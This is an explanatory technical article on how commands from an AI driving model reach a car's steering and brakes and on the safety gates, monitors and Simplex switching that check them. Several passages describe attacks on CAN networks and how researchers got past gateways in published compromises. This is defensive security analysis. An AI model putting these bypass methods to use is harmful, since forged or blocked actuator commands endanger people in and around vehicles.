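# Safety and security at the boundary between an AI driving model and a vehicle's steering and brakes

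## How an AI driving model's output reaches the steering and brakes

An AI driving model is a neural network that takes in data from a car's sensors and outputs driving instructions. It runs on a powerful processor, the AI computer, which sends commands over the car's internal network to smaller computers called actuator controllers. One controller turns commands into steering torque, another turns them into brake pressure, and a third sets the motor's torque. Many designs put a component between the AI computer and these controllers that passes, alters or blocks each command. Here, "gate" means any such component, whatever its maker calls it.

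In a car on the road, an AI driving model's output has to pass through control software, an in-vehicle network and the controllers in the steering and brakes. The term "end-to-end" driving can hide these steps. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described his company's driving model as trained "from camera-in to actuation-out", which refers to how the model is trained, not to the path its output takes in the car.

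### One command, from camera to wheel

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that works with many production cars, is the easiest system to follow because its maker, comma.ai, publishes most of the stages. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. One network reduces images from a wide camera and a narrow one to a compact set of features, and a second network uses the last two seconds of features to predict the next action. The action consists of two numbers, a desired curvature and a desired acceleration, which is negative for braking.

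Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn. A car that follows a bend of radius R at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/R. For a 600 m bend, that is 1.5 m/s² at 30 m/s and a quarter of that at 15 m/s. The same curvature from the model can therefore produce a gentle turn or a violent one, depending on the car's speed.

When comma.ai gave the model to 500 users for about two months, the model controlled only the steering, while a classical cruise controller still set the speed using radar and detection of the car ahead. So a car can get its steering commands from a learned model and its speed commands from hand-written code, and both need checking.

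A steering motor cannot act on a curvature, so the software has to translate it. DESOSA's *From vision to architecture* (2020), a study of openpilot's software, describes the steps used at the time. A camera process published frames, the model process read them and published its result, and a planner calculated the change in steering torque. A controller process then produced network messages, and an interface process passed them to the panda, a small separate board that writes to the car's network. Since then, comma.ai has moved some of the planner's work into the model, which now outputs curvature directly.

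Each brand of car has its own message layout. The comma.ai developer guide *What is a car port?* describes one set of files that composes the messages for a brand and separate safety code, belonging to the panda, that checks them. This separation helps because a mistake in the composing code does not automatically recur in the checking code. It helps less if the same person wrote both and misunderstood the car's messages.

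Vehicles that accept only pedal positions or motor voltages need a further conversion. Autoware's *Vehicle interface*, part of the documentation of an open-source self-driving stack, describes a converter that looks up the pedal value for each combination of speed and wanted acceleration. A gate can check the acceleration before this conversion or the pedal position after it. If the lookup table is wrong for a car with worn brakes, a gate before the converter will approve a command that the car then carries out badly.

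The gate itself takes several forms:

- In openpilot it is the panda. As comma.ai explained in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the board sends control messages to the car only while the driver has cruise control switched on, and pressing the brake pedal withdraws that permission at once.
- In Autoware it is a software module that selects one source of commands and limits abnormal values.
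- Tesla's 2019 computer had two chips that each made a plan. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, a safety processor compared the two plans before anything reached the actuators.
- For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA describes an end-to-end model that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds guardrails.

These designs protect against different problems. Comparing the plans from two chips catches a failed chip, but if both chips run the same model, both plans will contain the model's mistakes and the comparison will miss them. A separate board keeps working when the AI computer crashes, but a module on that computer may not.

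If a driving model sends a steering and a braking command every 10 ms, or 100 times per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) moves 0.3 m between one pair of commands and the next. openpilot's control loop runs at the same rate.

The command rate is easy to confuse with the delay between capturing an image and acting on it. The small research car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) ran its wheel control at 100 Hz, but its median delay was 60 ms, mostly from the wireless camera link. A production car would not send its camera images over Wi-Fi, so that figure does not carry over. But with a 60 ms delay, the car in the example would travel 1.8 m, the distance it covers in six command intervals, before acting on an image. A gate that checks only whether commands arrive on schedule will pass commands that are on time but based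 on an old image.

### The shared wires

Commands usually travel the last stretch to the steering and brakes over CAN, the Controller Area Network, which Bosch released in 1986 to reduce wiring. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, explains how it works. A CAN bus is a pair of wires shared by all the computers attached to it, with no central controller. Any computer may transmit when the wires are idle, and all the others receive the message, called a frame. Each frame starts with an identifier that marks its kind, such as a steering request, and receivers use it to keep or discard the frame. In classic CAN, a frame carries at most eight bytes of data.

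The identifier also sets the frame's priority. Lower identifiers go first because a 0 on the wires overrides a 1. Suppose two computers start sending at the same instant, one with identifier 100 (00001100100 in binary) and the other with identifier 200 (00011001000). Each compares every bit it sends with the bit on the wires. The first three bits agree. At the fourth, the second computer sends a 1 but reads a 0, so it stops and tries again later, while the first computer's frame goes through undamaged.

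Priority matters because the bus has limited capacity. A full frame takes up to 135 bits, including padding and the gap after it. At 1 Mbit/s, the top speed of classic CAN, at most 74 frames of that length fit into the 10 ms between two commands. An urgent frame with a low identifier waits only for the frame already being sent, about 0.13 ms at most, while one with a high identifier may wait much longer on a busy bus.

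CAN handles accidental faults well. Every frame carries a checksum that exposes most damage from electrical noise. Each computer also keeps an error counter, which rises by 8 every time one of its transmissions fails. When the counter passes 255, the computer disconnects itself from the bus. Starting from zero, a broken transmitter reaches that point after 32 failures in a row.

None of this establishes who sent a frame. The checksum involves no secret, so any sender can compute a valid one. By convention only one computer uses each identifier, but CAN does not enforce this. As *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) points out, any computer on the bus can send under another's identifier. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road-safety regulator, gives the example of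 a forged command to a traction-control actuator, which could apply the brakes when neither the driver nor any legitimate system intended it. Cryptographic tags on messages can authenticate the sender, but CAN does not supply them.

Carmakers limit the exposure by splitting the network. NHTSA recommends isolating computers that have wireless connections from those that control braking, steering and propulsion, and joining the segments through gateways with strict whitelist filtering, which pass only messages on a permitted list. For example, a gateway might send the car's speed to the entertainment system but block a steering request from it.

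A gateway uses a list to decide which kinds of message may cross between network segments, while a gate examines the values in those messages. One box can do both jobs. If the gateway's list allows steering requests from the AI computer, it also allows a request for full lock at 30 m/s, and only a gate will stop that request. A gateway also does not filter traffic within a segment, so a compromised computer on the same wires as the steering controller can send it messages directly.

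A review by Serag and colleagues suggests that a newer network would not solve most of CAN's security problems. It examines two successors to CAN and a form of Ethernet for shared wiring, and finds that most of the root causes of CAN's insecurity recur in them, because those causes come with any medium that many computers share, or with vehicles in general. The review also finds CAN easier to secure than its reputation suggests. The largest gap in the research is availability, which means keeping messages flowing at all. Of 107 papers with defences, 88 focus mainly on the integrity of messages and 5 mainly on availability. This gap matters for a moving car because a braking command that never arrives can do as much harm as a false one.

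### Faults, mistakes and attacks

Safety engineering deals with harm from faults and, when a neural network drives, from the model's mistakes. Security deals with harm from attacks, and NHTSA defines an attack as "an intentional action designed to cause harm".

An accidental fault and an attack can look identical from inside the car. If the car in the example brakes hard on an empty motorway, a memory error may have changed a number, the model may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, or someone may have sent a forged message. Semiconductor Engineering's *Smarter Cars, Higher Stakes* says that when duplicate computations disagree, the cause could be "a malicious attack or a gamma ray", and that the car should pull over either way.

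Engineers can calculate the risk from random hardware faults because these faults have a rate. If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. For example, if λ is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 hours, the probability that two such parts both fail within a given hour is about 10⁻¹⁰, provided they fail independently. Engineers fit two parts for this reason.

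Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts is no use for estimating the risk of an attack, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one part can try it on the other, where it will probably work. Attackers can also choose when to strike. Suppose a sudden swerve is deadly only during 1% of driving time, such as beside a lorry or on a bridge. A random fault has a one in a hundred chance of happening during that time, but an attacker can wait for it. The frequency of attacks depends on who has a motive and what tools they have, so one new tool can change it overnight. NHTSA also warns that unauthorized wireless access could spread rapidly to many vehicles.

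A model's mistakes fall between these cases. They can occur without any part breaking, and the network may give the same wrong output whenever the same scene appears, so a second copy doesn't help. Testers can try to estimate how often the mistake will occur from how often such scenes appear on the road. That estimate holds only while the scenes appear by chance, but someone who knows which image misleads the model can put it in front of the camera.

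A simple check on an AI driving model's output works the same way whether the model has erred or been hacked. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, described to Semiconductor Engineering a basic monitor that bypasses the model and makes sure the model does not order hard acceleration when the car in front is already too close. In Harrison's example, though, the monitor also relies on a camera, so false camera data could defeat both the model and the monitor.

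The gate is therefore both a safety mechanism and a target. Nobody can verify a large neural network line by line, so designers rest the safety claim on the gate, which is small enough to examine. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai tells users that they may change the model freely if they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. An intruder who controls only the AI computer can send only commands the gate allows. One who alters or bypasses the gate can command the steering and brakes without those limits, and one who tricks it into blocking good commands can disable the automation at a dangerous moment.

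### With a driver and without one

How much the gate must do depends on whether a person is supervising. openpilot is a level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, meaning it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. comma.ai's *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Under the steering limits, maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways.

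In the running example, the car travels 27 m and receives 90 commands in 0.9 seconds. If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be about 2.5 m/s², and a single wrong command would shift the car by about an eighth of a millimetre before the next one replaced it. Within such limits, the danger comes from a run of bad commands, which the driver has most of a second to notice and end.

That is the reasoning behind comma.ai's rule that in a level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". The gate can block a command and leave the driver to take over, but this depends on the driver paying attention. comma.ai calls an alert driver necessary but not sufficient, and the software that monitors the driver runs on the main device, outside the panda. The limits also don't stop slow errors, such as the model steering the car gently towards a barrier.

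Without a driver to take over, blocking a command is unsafe unless something replaces it. On the 600 m bend, a car at 30 m/s that stopped turning and went straight would be 0.75 m off its path after one second and 3 m off, most of a lane's width, after two. Autoware's gate can therefore switch from the normal controller to an external operator, or to emergency commands for a "minimal risk maneuver", a planned way of bringing the vehicle to a stop. On the vehicle's side of the interface, Autoware specifies an emergency stop if commands arrive too infrequently for the current speed. An emergency stop is also risky, because the car in the example, braking firmly at 6 m/s², needs five seconds and 75 m to stop and may then be standing in a live traffic lane with nobody at the wheel.

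## Finding every way a wrong command can reach the actuators

A gate protects a car only from the commands that pass through it. Suppose the gate in the example car blocks any steering command that would accelerate the car sideways at more than 3 m/s². Its maker wants to claim that the car will never swerve harder than that while the model is driving. That claim is false if another computer can send steering requests directly to the steering controller, however well the gate works. Any safety claim about the vehicle therefore requires first finding every device that can send commands to the steering or brakes.

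### Working back from the actuators

The search should start at the actuator controllers and work backwards, because a drawing that starts at the AI computer tends to show only the route the designers intended.

1. For each actuator controller, list every message that changes what it does. Requests for torque or pressure are the obvious ones. Diagnostic commands that switch a function off, firmware updates and the measurements the controller relies on also belong on the list. Many steering systems give more assistance at low speed, for instance, so a false speed message can change what an approved steering request does to the car.
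2. For each message, list every computer that can put it on the wires. On a CAN bus, that means every computer on the segment, since any of them can use any identifier.
3. For each gateway on the segment, look up which messages it lets in from elsewhere, and repeat step 2 on the other side. Continue until each path ends outside the car, at a radio, a socket or a person with tools.
4. Delete the gate from the drawing. Any path that still leads from a sender to an actuator controller bypasses the gate.
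5. List everything that can change the gate, such as updates, settings, debugging connections and keys. Someone who can rewrite the gate has no need to go around it.

Step 4 is a standard test on a graph in which each computer is a point and an arrow from one computer to another means the first can deliver a message to the second. A short program can run the test on the car's network description, and engineers can rerun it whenever someone adds a computer or edits a gateway's rules.

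Suppose the gate in the example car sits between the AI computer and a CAN bus that holds the steering, brake and motor controllers, and that a central gateway joins this bus to the rest of the car. The inventory might then look like this:

| Sender | Route to the actuator controllers | Through the gate? | What would close or control the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computer, main link | Straight to the gate | Yes | The gate's own checks |
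| AI computer, second bus | A spare link for logging or backup | No | Remove the link, or make it receive-only in hardware |
| Diagnostic port | Central gateway | No | Authenticate the tool; refuse risky commands while the car moves |
| Telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network | Central gateway | No | Block driving requests; accept updates only when parked |
| Infotainment computer | Central gateway | No | Block driving requests |
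| The gateway's own firmware | Already on the actuator bus | No | Accept only signed updates; have the actuator controllers check who sent each command |
| A device that someone adds to the wiring | Already on the actuator bus | No | Have the actuator controllers check who sent each command |
| Driver's pedals and steering wheel | Direct | No, on purpose | A separate safety argument |

Seven of the eight routes to the actuators bypass the gate, even though the drawing correctly shows the intended path from AI computer to gate to actuators. The driver's controls have to stay outside the gate, so the maker's claim should cover only automated commands and name each exception.

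Either of two designs would close most of the other routes. The maker can put the actuator controllers on their own bus, with the gate as the only other computer on it. Emergency braking, parking assistance and diagnostics then have to go through the gate too, which makes it larger and harder to examine. Alternatively, the actuator controllers can reject any driving command that lacks a cryptographic tag from the gate. This leaves the wiring unchanged but gives attackers a reason to steal the gate's key.

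Two buses that appear separate on a diagram may share one pair of wires. *CAN XL* (2024), a brochure from the industry association CAN in Automation, advertises that the newest version of CAN can run several older CAN networks on a single physical one. In a car built that way, a computer that disrupts the shared wires could block communication on both the main bus and its backup.

Added devices are easy to overlook because they appear in no design document. According to the CAN security review by Serag and colleagues, someone with brief physical access can install one at the diagnostic port during a service or on exposed wiring behind a bumper or headlight. Owners install them too. *Latest news* (Fischer and Zeltwanger, 2026) reports that hackers in Poland, Ukraine and other countries supplied modules that plug into the CAN network of Tesla cars and fake their location, and that Tesla remotely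 disabled its FSD driving function. The inventory therefore has to cover devices that owners install against the maker's wishes. It should also include the remote command that switches off the driving function.

With a software gate like Autoware's, the drawing has to include the command's path inside the computer. A command leaves one program, passes through the operating system's network software and then through a driver, the code that writes to the CAN hardware. *SECV*, a paper by Kayondo, You and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, points out that an intruder can forge messages at each of these stages. The network software and the driver both come after the gate, so an intruder who controls either one can bypass it without tampering with the wiring.

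### Five cars whose gateways failed

Kayondo and colleagues also examined five published compromises of production cars: a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, a Tesla Model S in 2016 and 2017, BMW cars in 2019, a Mercedes-Benz in 2021, and a Tesla Model 3 between 2022 and 2024. In all five, security researchers entered through a computer with an outside connection, took control of it, and then got past the filtering of the gateway that protected the driving network.

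Researchers got past the gateway's filtering in two ways. In the Mercedes and BMW, the gateway ran as designed but still let their messages through. They imitated trusted services in the Mercedes, and in the BMW they used control messages that the gateway failed to check. In the Jeep, they replaced the gateway's firmware with a version that didn't filter messages, then demonstrated remote control of the brakes, engine and transmission at highway speed. Fiat Chrysler later recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install a fix.

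The Tesla cases involved both ways. On the Model S, the researchers changed the gateway's filters and its firmware. Tesla then began to sign its firmware, but the researchers bypassed the signing through a flaw in the update process. In 2022, a different team sent traffic past the Model 3's internal firewall, and the car automatically translated it into CAN frames. The team altered the gateway's firmware in 2023 and again reached the CAN network from the connected side in 2024. So Tesla had still not found every path after responding to a published compromise.

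According to Kayondo and colleagues, the filters fail because their rules date from a time when each computer did one fixed job, so the gateway could use a message's identifier to determine its source and purpose. A modern connected computer runs a full operating system and many applications that all send messages through the same link, and the gateway has no information about which application sent a message. The researchers' remedy, SECV, attaches proof of the sending application to each message.

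An AI computer has the same weakness because it also runs a large operating system with many programs, and it may receive updates by radio. When a gate receives a well-formed steering command from that computer, the command may have come from the driving model or from something else running there, and its form doesn't show which.

Five cases cannot show how often such attacks happen, and Kayondo and colleagues chose them to motivate a defence. However, they add that all but a few of the attack paths in a broader survey fit the same pattern. For someone assessing a boundary, the cases count against the common argument that the infotainment computer is harmless because a gateway filters its messages. That argument is incomplete without evidence about the gateway's rules and who can change them.

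The paths also begin further from the actuators than they used to. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology of 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software, from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications accounted for 36.2% of them, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics for 14.8%. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of the vulnerabilities were rated high severity, and that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade.

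These shares cover only reported flaws, so some of the shift may reflect where people look. Anyone can download and examine a car's phone app, while the code in a brake controller is hard to get. Basu told Öz that the findings do not mean every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

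The study is still useful for the inventory because it includes the phone app and the maker's cloud service as starting points. Basu's team also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code), some of them shared between projects. If the telematics unit and the gateway contain the same library, one flaw may let an attacker through both, and an engineer who counts the two units as independent barriers will overestimate the protection.

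### Faults and their deliberate counterparts

Once a sender has a path to the actuators, it can do harm in a limited number of ways. Safety engineers already have names for the ways communication can fail by accident, and an attacker can cause each of these failures deliberately.

| Fault | Accidental cause | Deliberate counterpart | Usual defence against the fault | Against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
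| Corruption | Electrical noise flips bits | Someone alters a frame or writes false data | Checksum | Fails: the attacker computes a matching checksum |
| Loss | A loose connector; a computer that restarts | Someone destroys frames or forces the sender off the bus | Retransmission; an alarm when messages stop | Retransmission fails while the interference lasts. The alarm works, but the attacker can set it off at will |
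| Delay | A busy bus | Someone fills the bus with urgent frames | High priority for important messages; a deadline at the receiver | Priority fails: the attacker can claim a higher one. The deadline still exposes a message that has not arrived |
| Repetition | A gateway sends an old frame twice | Someone records a valid command and sends it later | A counter in the message | Fails: the attacker writes in the number the receiver expects |
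| Insertion | A faulty computer sends an unwanted message | Someone adds false commands | A list of permitted identifiers; a check on timing | The list fails: the attacker uses a permitted identifier. The timing check catches only extra messages, not ones that replace the real sender's |
| Wrong sender | Two computers use one identifier by mistake | Someone imitates another computer | One identifier per computer | Fails: nothing enforces the rule |

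Checksums detect accidental corruption but not forgery. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster, 2015) describes the 15-bit checksum at the end of each CAN frame. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled frame has roughly a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching its checksum, while a forged frame always matches. A longer checksum only makes an accidental match less likely. CAN in Automation's *Controller Area Network extended data-field length (CAN XL)* lists two checksum fields per frame as a gain in reliability, but these don't protect against forgery either.

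Foster explains that the acknowledgement in a CAN frame confirms only that at least one computer received the frame. It is therefore weak protection even against faults. If the brake controller has lost its connection but the dashboard is still connected, the sender of a braking command still gets an acknowledgement.

An attacker can also exploit the rule that makes a failing computer disconnect itself from the bus. Serag and colleagues describe several published attacks that cause errors in a working computer's messages until it disconnects. If that computer is the gate, the car loses its automated steering and braking commands even though every component follows the CAN rules.

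A compromised computer may also ignore those rules. Serag and colleagues sort attackers by how deeply they control the CAN hardware:

- An attacker who controls only the software can send complete, well-formed messages, and this already allows forgery, replay and flooding.
- An attacker who also controls the CAN controller, the chip function that enforces the protocol, can interfere with single bits while another computer is transmitting.
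- An attacker with special equipment on the wires can manipulate voltages as well.

The review cites research that achieved the second kind of control remotely on many ordinary vehicle computers. Engineers once assumed this required physical access. An inventory is therefore out of date if it assumes a remote intruder can send only well-formed frames, and so is a defence that relies on the computer the intruder controls to disconnect after too many errors.

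### Whether a different network would help

Some engineers want to replace CAN, and the obvious candidate is its newest version, CAN XL, which carries much longer messages at higher speed. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports a formal mathematical analysis of the standard's rules. The researchers found seven previously unknown flaws and confirmed them in commercial CAN XL hardware, on a test setup that imitates a vehicle network. They also found that the core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known weakness of the older versions.

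All of the attacks require the attacker to already control a computer on the network. From there, the attacker can intercept and replace messages, take a chosen computer offline, or send different information to different computers. The last of these undermines any safety monitor that listens to the bus in parallel with the brake controller, because the monitor may read a harmless value while the controller reads a dangerous one. A gate in the command path that retransmits each command itself avoids this problem on its input side.

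Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN. The flaws are in the CAN XL standard, so every device that follows it has them, though few production cars use CAN XL yet. The researchers have proposed changes to the standard, and one manufacturer has released a fix for its device.

The review by Serag and colleagues finds that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests. It traces the known attacks to nine root causes, only two of which are specific to the CAN family: its error-handling rules and the way receivers sample each bit. It also gives three reasons why defences are missing, all of which would apply to any other shared network. Managing keys is hard on a shared medium, cutting off a misbehaving computer is expensive, and judging whether a message makes sense requires a model of the whole vehicle.

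CAN's error rules also help defenders. A monitoring device can destroy a forged frame while it is still on the wires, so no receiver accepts it. The Ethernet variant in the review lacks this feature, and the review predicts that forgery and flooding would be harder to stop there. For classic CAN, the review reports effective defences against seven of ten types of attack on message integrity. Pese (2025) presents MichiCAN, a defence that needs no new network. It uses the CAN controllers already built into modern chips to detect flooding attacks, then forces the attacking computer off the bus. It worked on a prototype bus and in a real vehicle.

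The case that CAN can be secured is good for false messages but much weaker for missing ones. The review counts a defence as effective if someone has analysed it for CAN, even if nobody has run it on a bus. It finds no effective defence against any of the four types of attack that disrupt message transmission at the CAN controller level. Forcing an attacking computer off the bus works only if it follows the error rules, and can be dangerous if that computer also operates the brakes. The review describes its predictions for newer networks as indicative. The CAN XL analysis supports several of them with tests on real hardware, but five researchers worked on both, so they are not fully independent.

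The most useful part of the review for a gate designer is its analysis of an ideal network, on which no computer can overhear, imitate or block another. Six of the fourteen attacks would still work there because they come from the computers, not the wires. In one of them, the legitimate sender sends false data. A compromised AI computer could still order full braking with a correctly addressed and signed command. On a real network, if the AI computer, the gate and the brake controller all share the same key, an intruder on the AI computer can also produce commands that appear to come from the gate.

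### Analysing hazards and threats together

After making the inventory of paths, engineers have to decide which ones matter. Safety and security teams traditionally do this separately, with different methods.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, is a common method for analyzing safety. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw which component controls which. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe: it isn't given when the car needs it; it is given when it does harm; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. They look for causes of each unsafe case they find. The security extension, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes to that search.

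Security teams use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to list what an attacker could affect, trace the attack paths, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide which risks to reduce. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, skill, equipment and access that an attack requires. TARA is part of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Kumar, Kumar and Sankar M (2026), in *Automotive Cybersecurity*, say that this standard and UN Regulation No. 155 are shaping industry practice. Zelle (2024) used TARA to find the critical points of attack in electric vehicles, then addressed both the internal networks and the charging infrastructure, whose connection to the vehicle is easy to miss in an inventory that starts from the steering wheel.

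The second STPA question can be applied to the example car's braking command. The car is travelling at 30 m/s on a clear motorway, with a van 30 m behind it at the same speed, when something orders braking at 6 m/s². The van's driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 75 m to stop and the van needs 135 m, so the van would have to start 60 m back to avoid a collision. From 30 m, it hits the car 3.8 seconds after the car starts braking, at a difference in speed of about 40 km/h.

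As with steering, the hazard is a sustained run of wrong commands, since a single one takes only 0.06 m/s off the car's speed. The row for this hazard, turned on its side, looks like this:

| Unneeded hard braking at 30 m/s | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model keeps mistaking a shadow for an obstacle | An intruder on the infotainment computer forges braking requests |
| Path | AI computer, gate, brake controller | Infotainment computer, gateway, brake controller |
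| Through the gate? | Yes | No |
| Harm | Severe | Severe |
| Likelihood | A rate, estimated from driving data | A feasibility rating: medium |
| Requirement | The gate limits hard braking that other evidence does not support | The brake controller refuses automated requests that did not come through the gate |

The team keeps a rate for the accident but gives the attack a score. Suppose it scores severe harm at 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and the forged request scores 4. Stricter rules in the gateway are weak grounds for lowering that score, because researchers got past the gateway in all five cars that Kayondo and colleagues examined. If the brake controller itself rejects the request, the intruder also has to defeat the gate or steal its key, so the team can better justify a 3 or a 2.

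Doing both analyses in one row also exposes conflicts between remedies that each look sound in the analysis of the team that proposed them. To guard against lost braking commands, a safety engineer may add a backup sender with its own wire to the brake controller, but that wire is a new path around the gate. A security engineer may have the brake controller reject every request without a valid tag, but then a fault in the key storage disables automatic braking even when there is a real obstacle ahead.

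The inventory comes first because the method can only find causes on paths that someone has drawn. The method also shows that closing every other route does not stop a mistake by the driving model or a false command from an intruder on the AI computer, since both reach the brakes through the gate. Protection against them depends on how well the gate checks the command itself.

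## Checking whether a command is safe to carry out

The gate passes a command only if the car will still be in a state from which a simple fallback can bring it to safety. This check doesn't require the gate to be able to drive well.

### The Simplex design

Control engineers call this arrangement Simplex. Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 so that operators could try new, complicated controllers on systems that must not fail. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks. The design has an untrusted high-performance controller, a safe controller that does less but behaves predictably, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, the driving model is the untrusted controller, and the safe controller might only hold the lane and brake.

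One cycle works like this:

1. The driving model proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the car will remain in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident.
3. If it will, the monitor passes the command.
4. If it won't, the monitor discards the command and the safe controller takes over.
5. The monitor returns control to the model only once the car is well inside the recoverable region. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate many times a second.

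The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped lorry and the safe controller can brake at 6 m/s², so the car needs 75 m to stop. If the monitor waits until the lorry is 60 m away, the car will hit it at about 48 km/h, even with the safe controller braking at the full 6 m/s². The monitor must therefore act before anything has visibly gone wrong, and some of its interventions will look unnecessary afterwards.

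Nesti and colleagues worked out a recoverable region for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of the angles of the pole and arm and how fast each is changing. The monitor combines these into an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed 4 × 4 matrix. The index is 0 at perfect balance and rises as the pole or arm moves away from it. Nobody can calculate the true recoverable region exactly, so the researchers chose P to fit the largest ellipsoid they could inside it. States on the ellipsoid's surface have an index of 1. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and switches back when it falls below 0.1.

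This monitor needs only the state of the pendulum and a model of how the safe controller behaves. It never examines the neural network's output, so an engineer can replace the network without redoing the calculation. The calculation took less than half a microsecond.

Nesti and colleagues point out that a single bad command can take the system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one, so strictly the monitor should predict the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time was short and their ellipsoid was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

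A car's gate can include the prediction with little computation. If the example car accelerates at 2 m/s² for one 10 ms interval, it travels 0.3 m and its stopping distance grows by about 0.1 m, so the gate should act 0.4 m earlier than it would if it checked only the present state. If the gate checks only every 100 ms, this allowance grows to about 4 m.

### Fixed limits

The simplest check compares each command with a fixed limit. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) gives openpilot's limits at the time as 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. This check needs no sensors and only a few lines of code, and it works the same way whatever else in the car has failed.

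A fixed deceleration limit is hard to choose because one that prevents needless hard braking also weakens braking for a real obstacle. At 3.5 m/s², the example car needs 129 m to stop instead of 75 m, so another system must handle emergency braking if the gate uses that limit.

A fixed limit works even less well for steering. A turn of 10 m radius is ordinary in a car park, but at 30 m/s it would require a sideways acceleration of 90 m/s², many times what tyres can provide. To keep the example car below 3 m/s² at motorway speed, a fixed limit would have to forbid every turn with a radius under 300 m, and the car could then never turn at a junction.

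### Limits that depend on the car's state

A gate can avoid this by setting a fixed limit on sideways acceleration and calculating the maximum curvature from the speed. A limit of 3 m/s² then gives a minimum turning radius of 300 m at 30 m/s, 75 m at 15 m/s and about 8 m at 5 m/s.

comma.ai moved in this direction in 2025. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, new safety code for Tesla cars, which accept steering commands as angles, holds one maximum sideways acceleration and one maximum jerk at all speeds. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so limiting it stops the steering from snapping from one permitted value to another. The notes announce the same scheme for certain Toyota, Ford and Nissan cars.

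A gate with a speed-dependent steering limit relies on an accurate speed measurement. If the measured speed is 10 m/s when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the gate will permit a turn with a radius of 33 m and a sideways acceleration of 27 m/s², nine times the intended limit. A designer who uses such a limit should compare at least two sources of speed and have the gate use the higher reading for steering.

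The most useful check of this type asks whether the car can stop within the road that is known to be clear. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the usual formula:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 s, braking at 6 m/s² and a 2 m margin, the example car needs 6 + 75 + 2 = 83 m of clear road ahead. If it has less, the gate should refuse any command except braking.

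Small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Case | During the delay | Braking | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, 0.2 s delay, 6 m/s² | 6 m | 75 m | 2 m | 83 m |
| The same with a 0.5 s delay | 15 m | 75 m | 2 m | 92 m |
| The same as the first, but on a slippery road, 3 m/s² | 6 m | 150 m | 2 m | 158 m |
| The same as the first, but at 15 m/s | 3 m | 19 m | 2 m | 24 m |

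On the slippery road, a gate that assumes dry-road braking will act 75 m too late. The formula should therefore use a deceleration the car can achieve in the worst conditions the maker allows the system to drive in, unless the gate has a trustworthy estimate of grip.

The clear distance is also uncertain, so Or's version subtracts the possible error before comparing. If the sensors show 90 m of clear road but could be wrong by 10 m, the gate should use 80 m, and the example car should already be braking.

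Treating the car ahead as a fixed obstacle makes the rule too strict in traffic. At 30 m/s, 83 m is a gap of 2.8 seconds, and many motorway drivers follow more closely. The gate can instead allow for the distance the other car would need to stop. If that car is also travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 56 m, so the required gap falls to about 27 m. This works only if the gate has the other car's speed and a realistic limit on how hard it can brake. A 27 m gap is also too short if the car ahead hits something and stops almost instantly.

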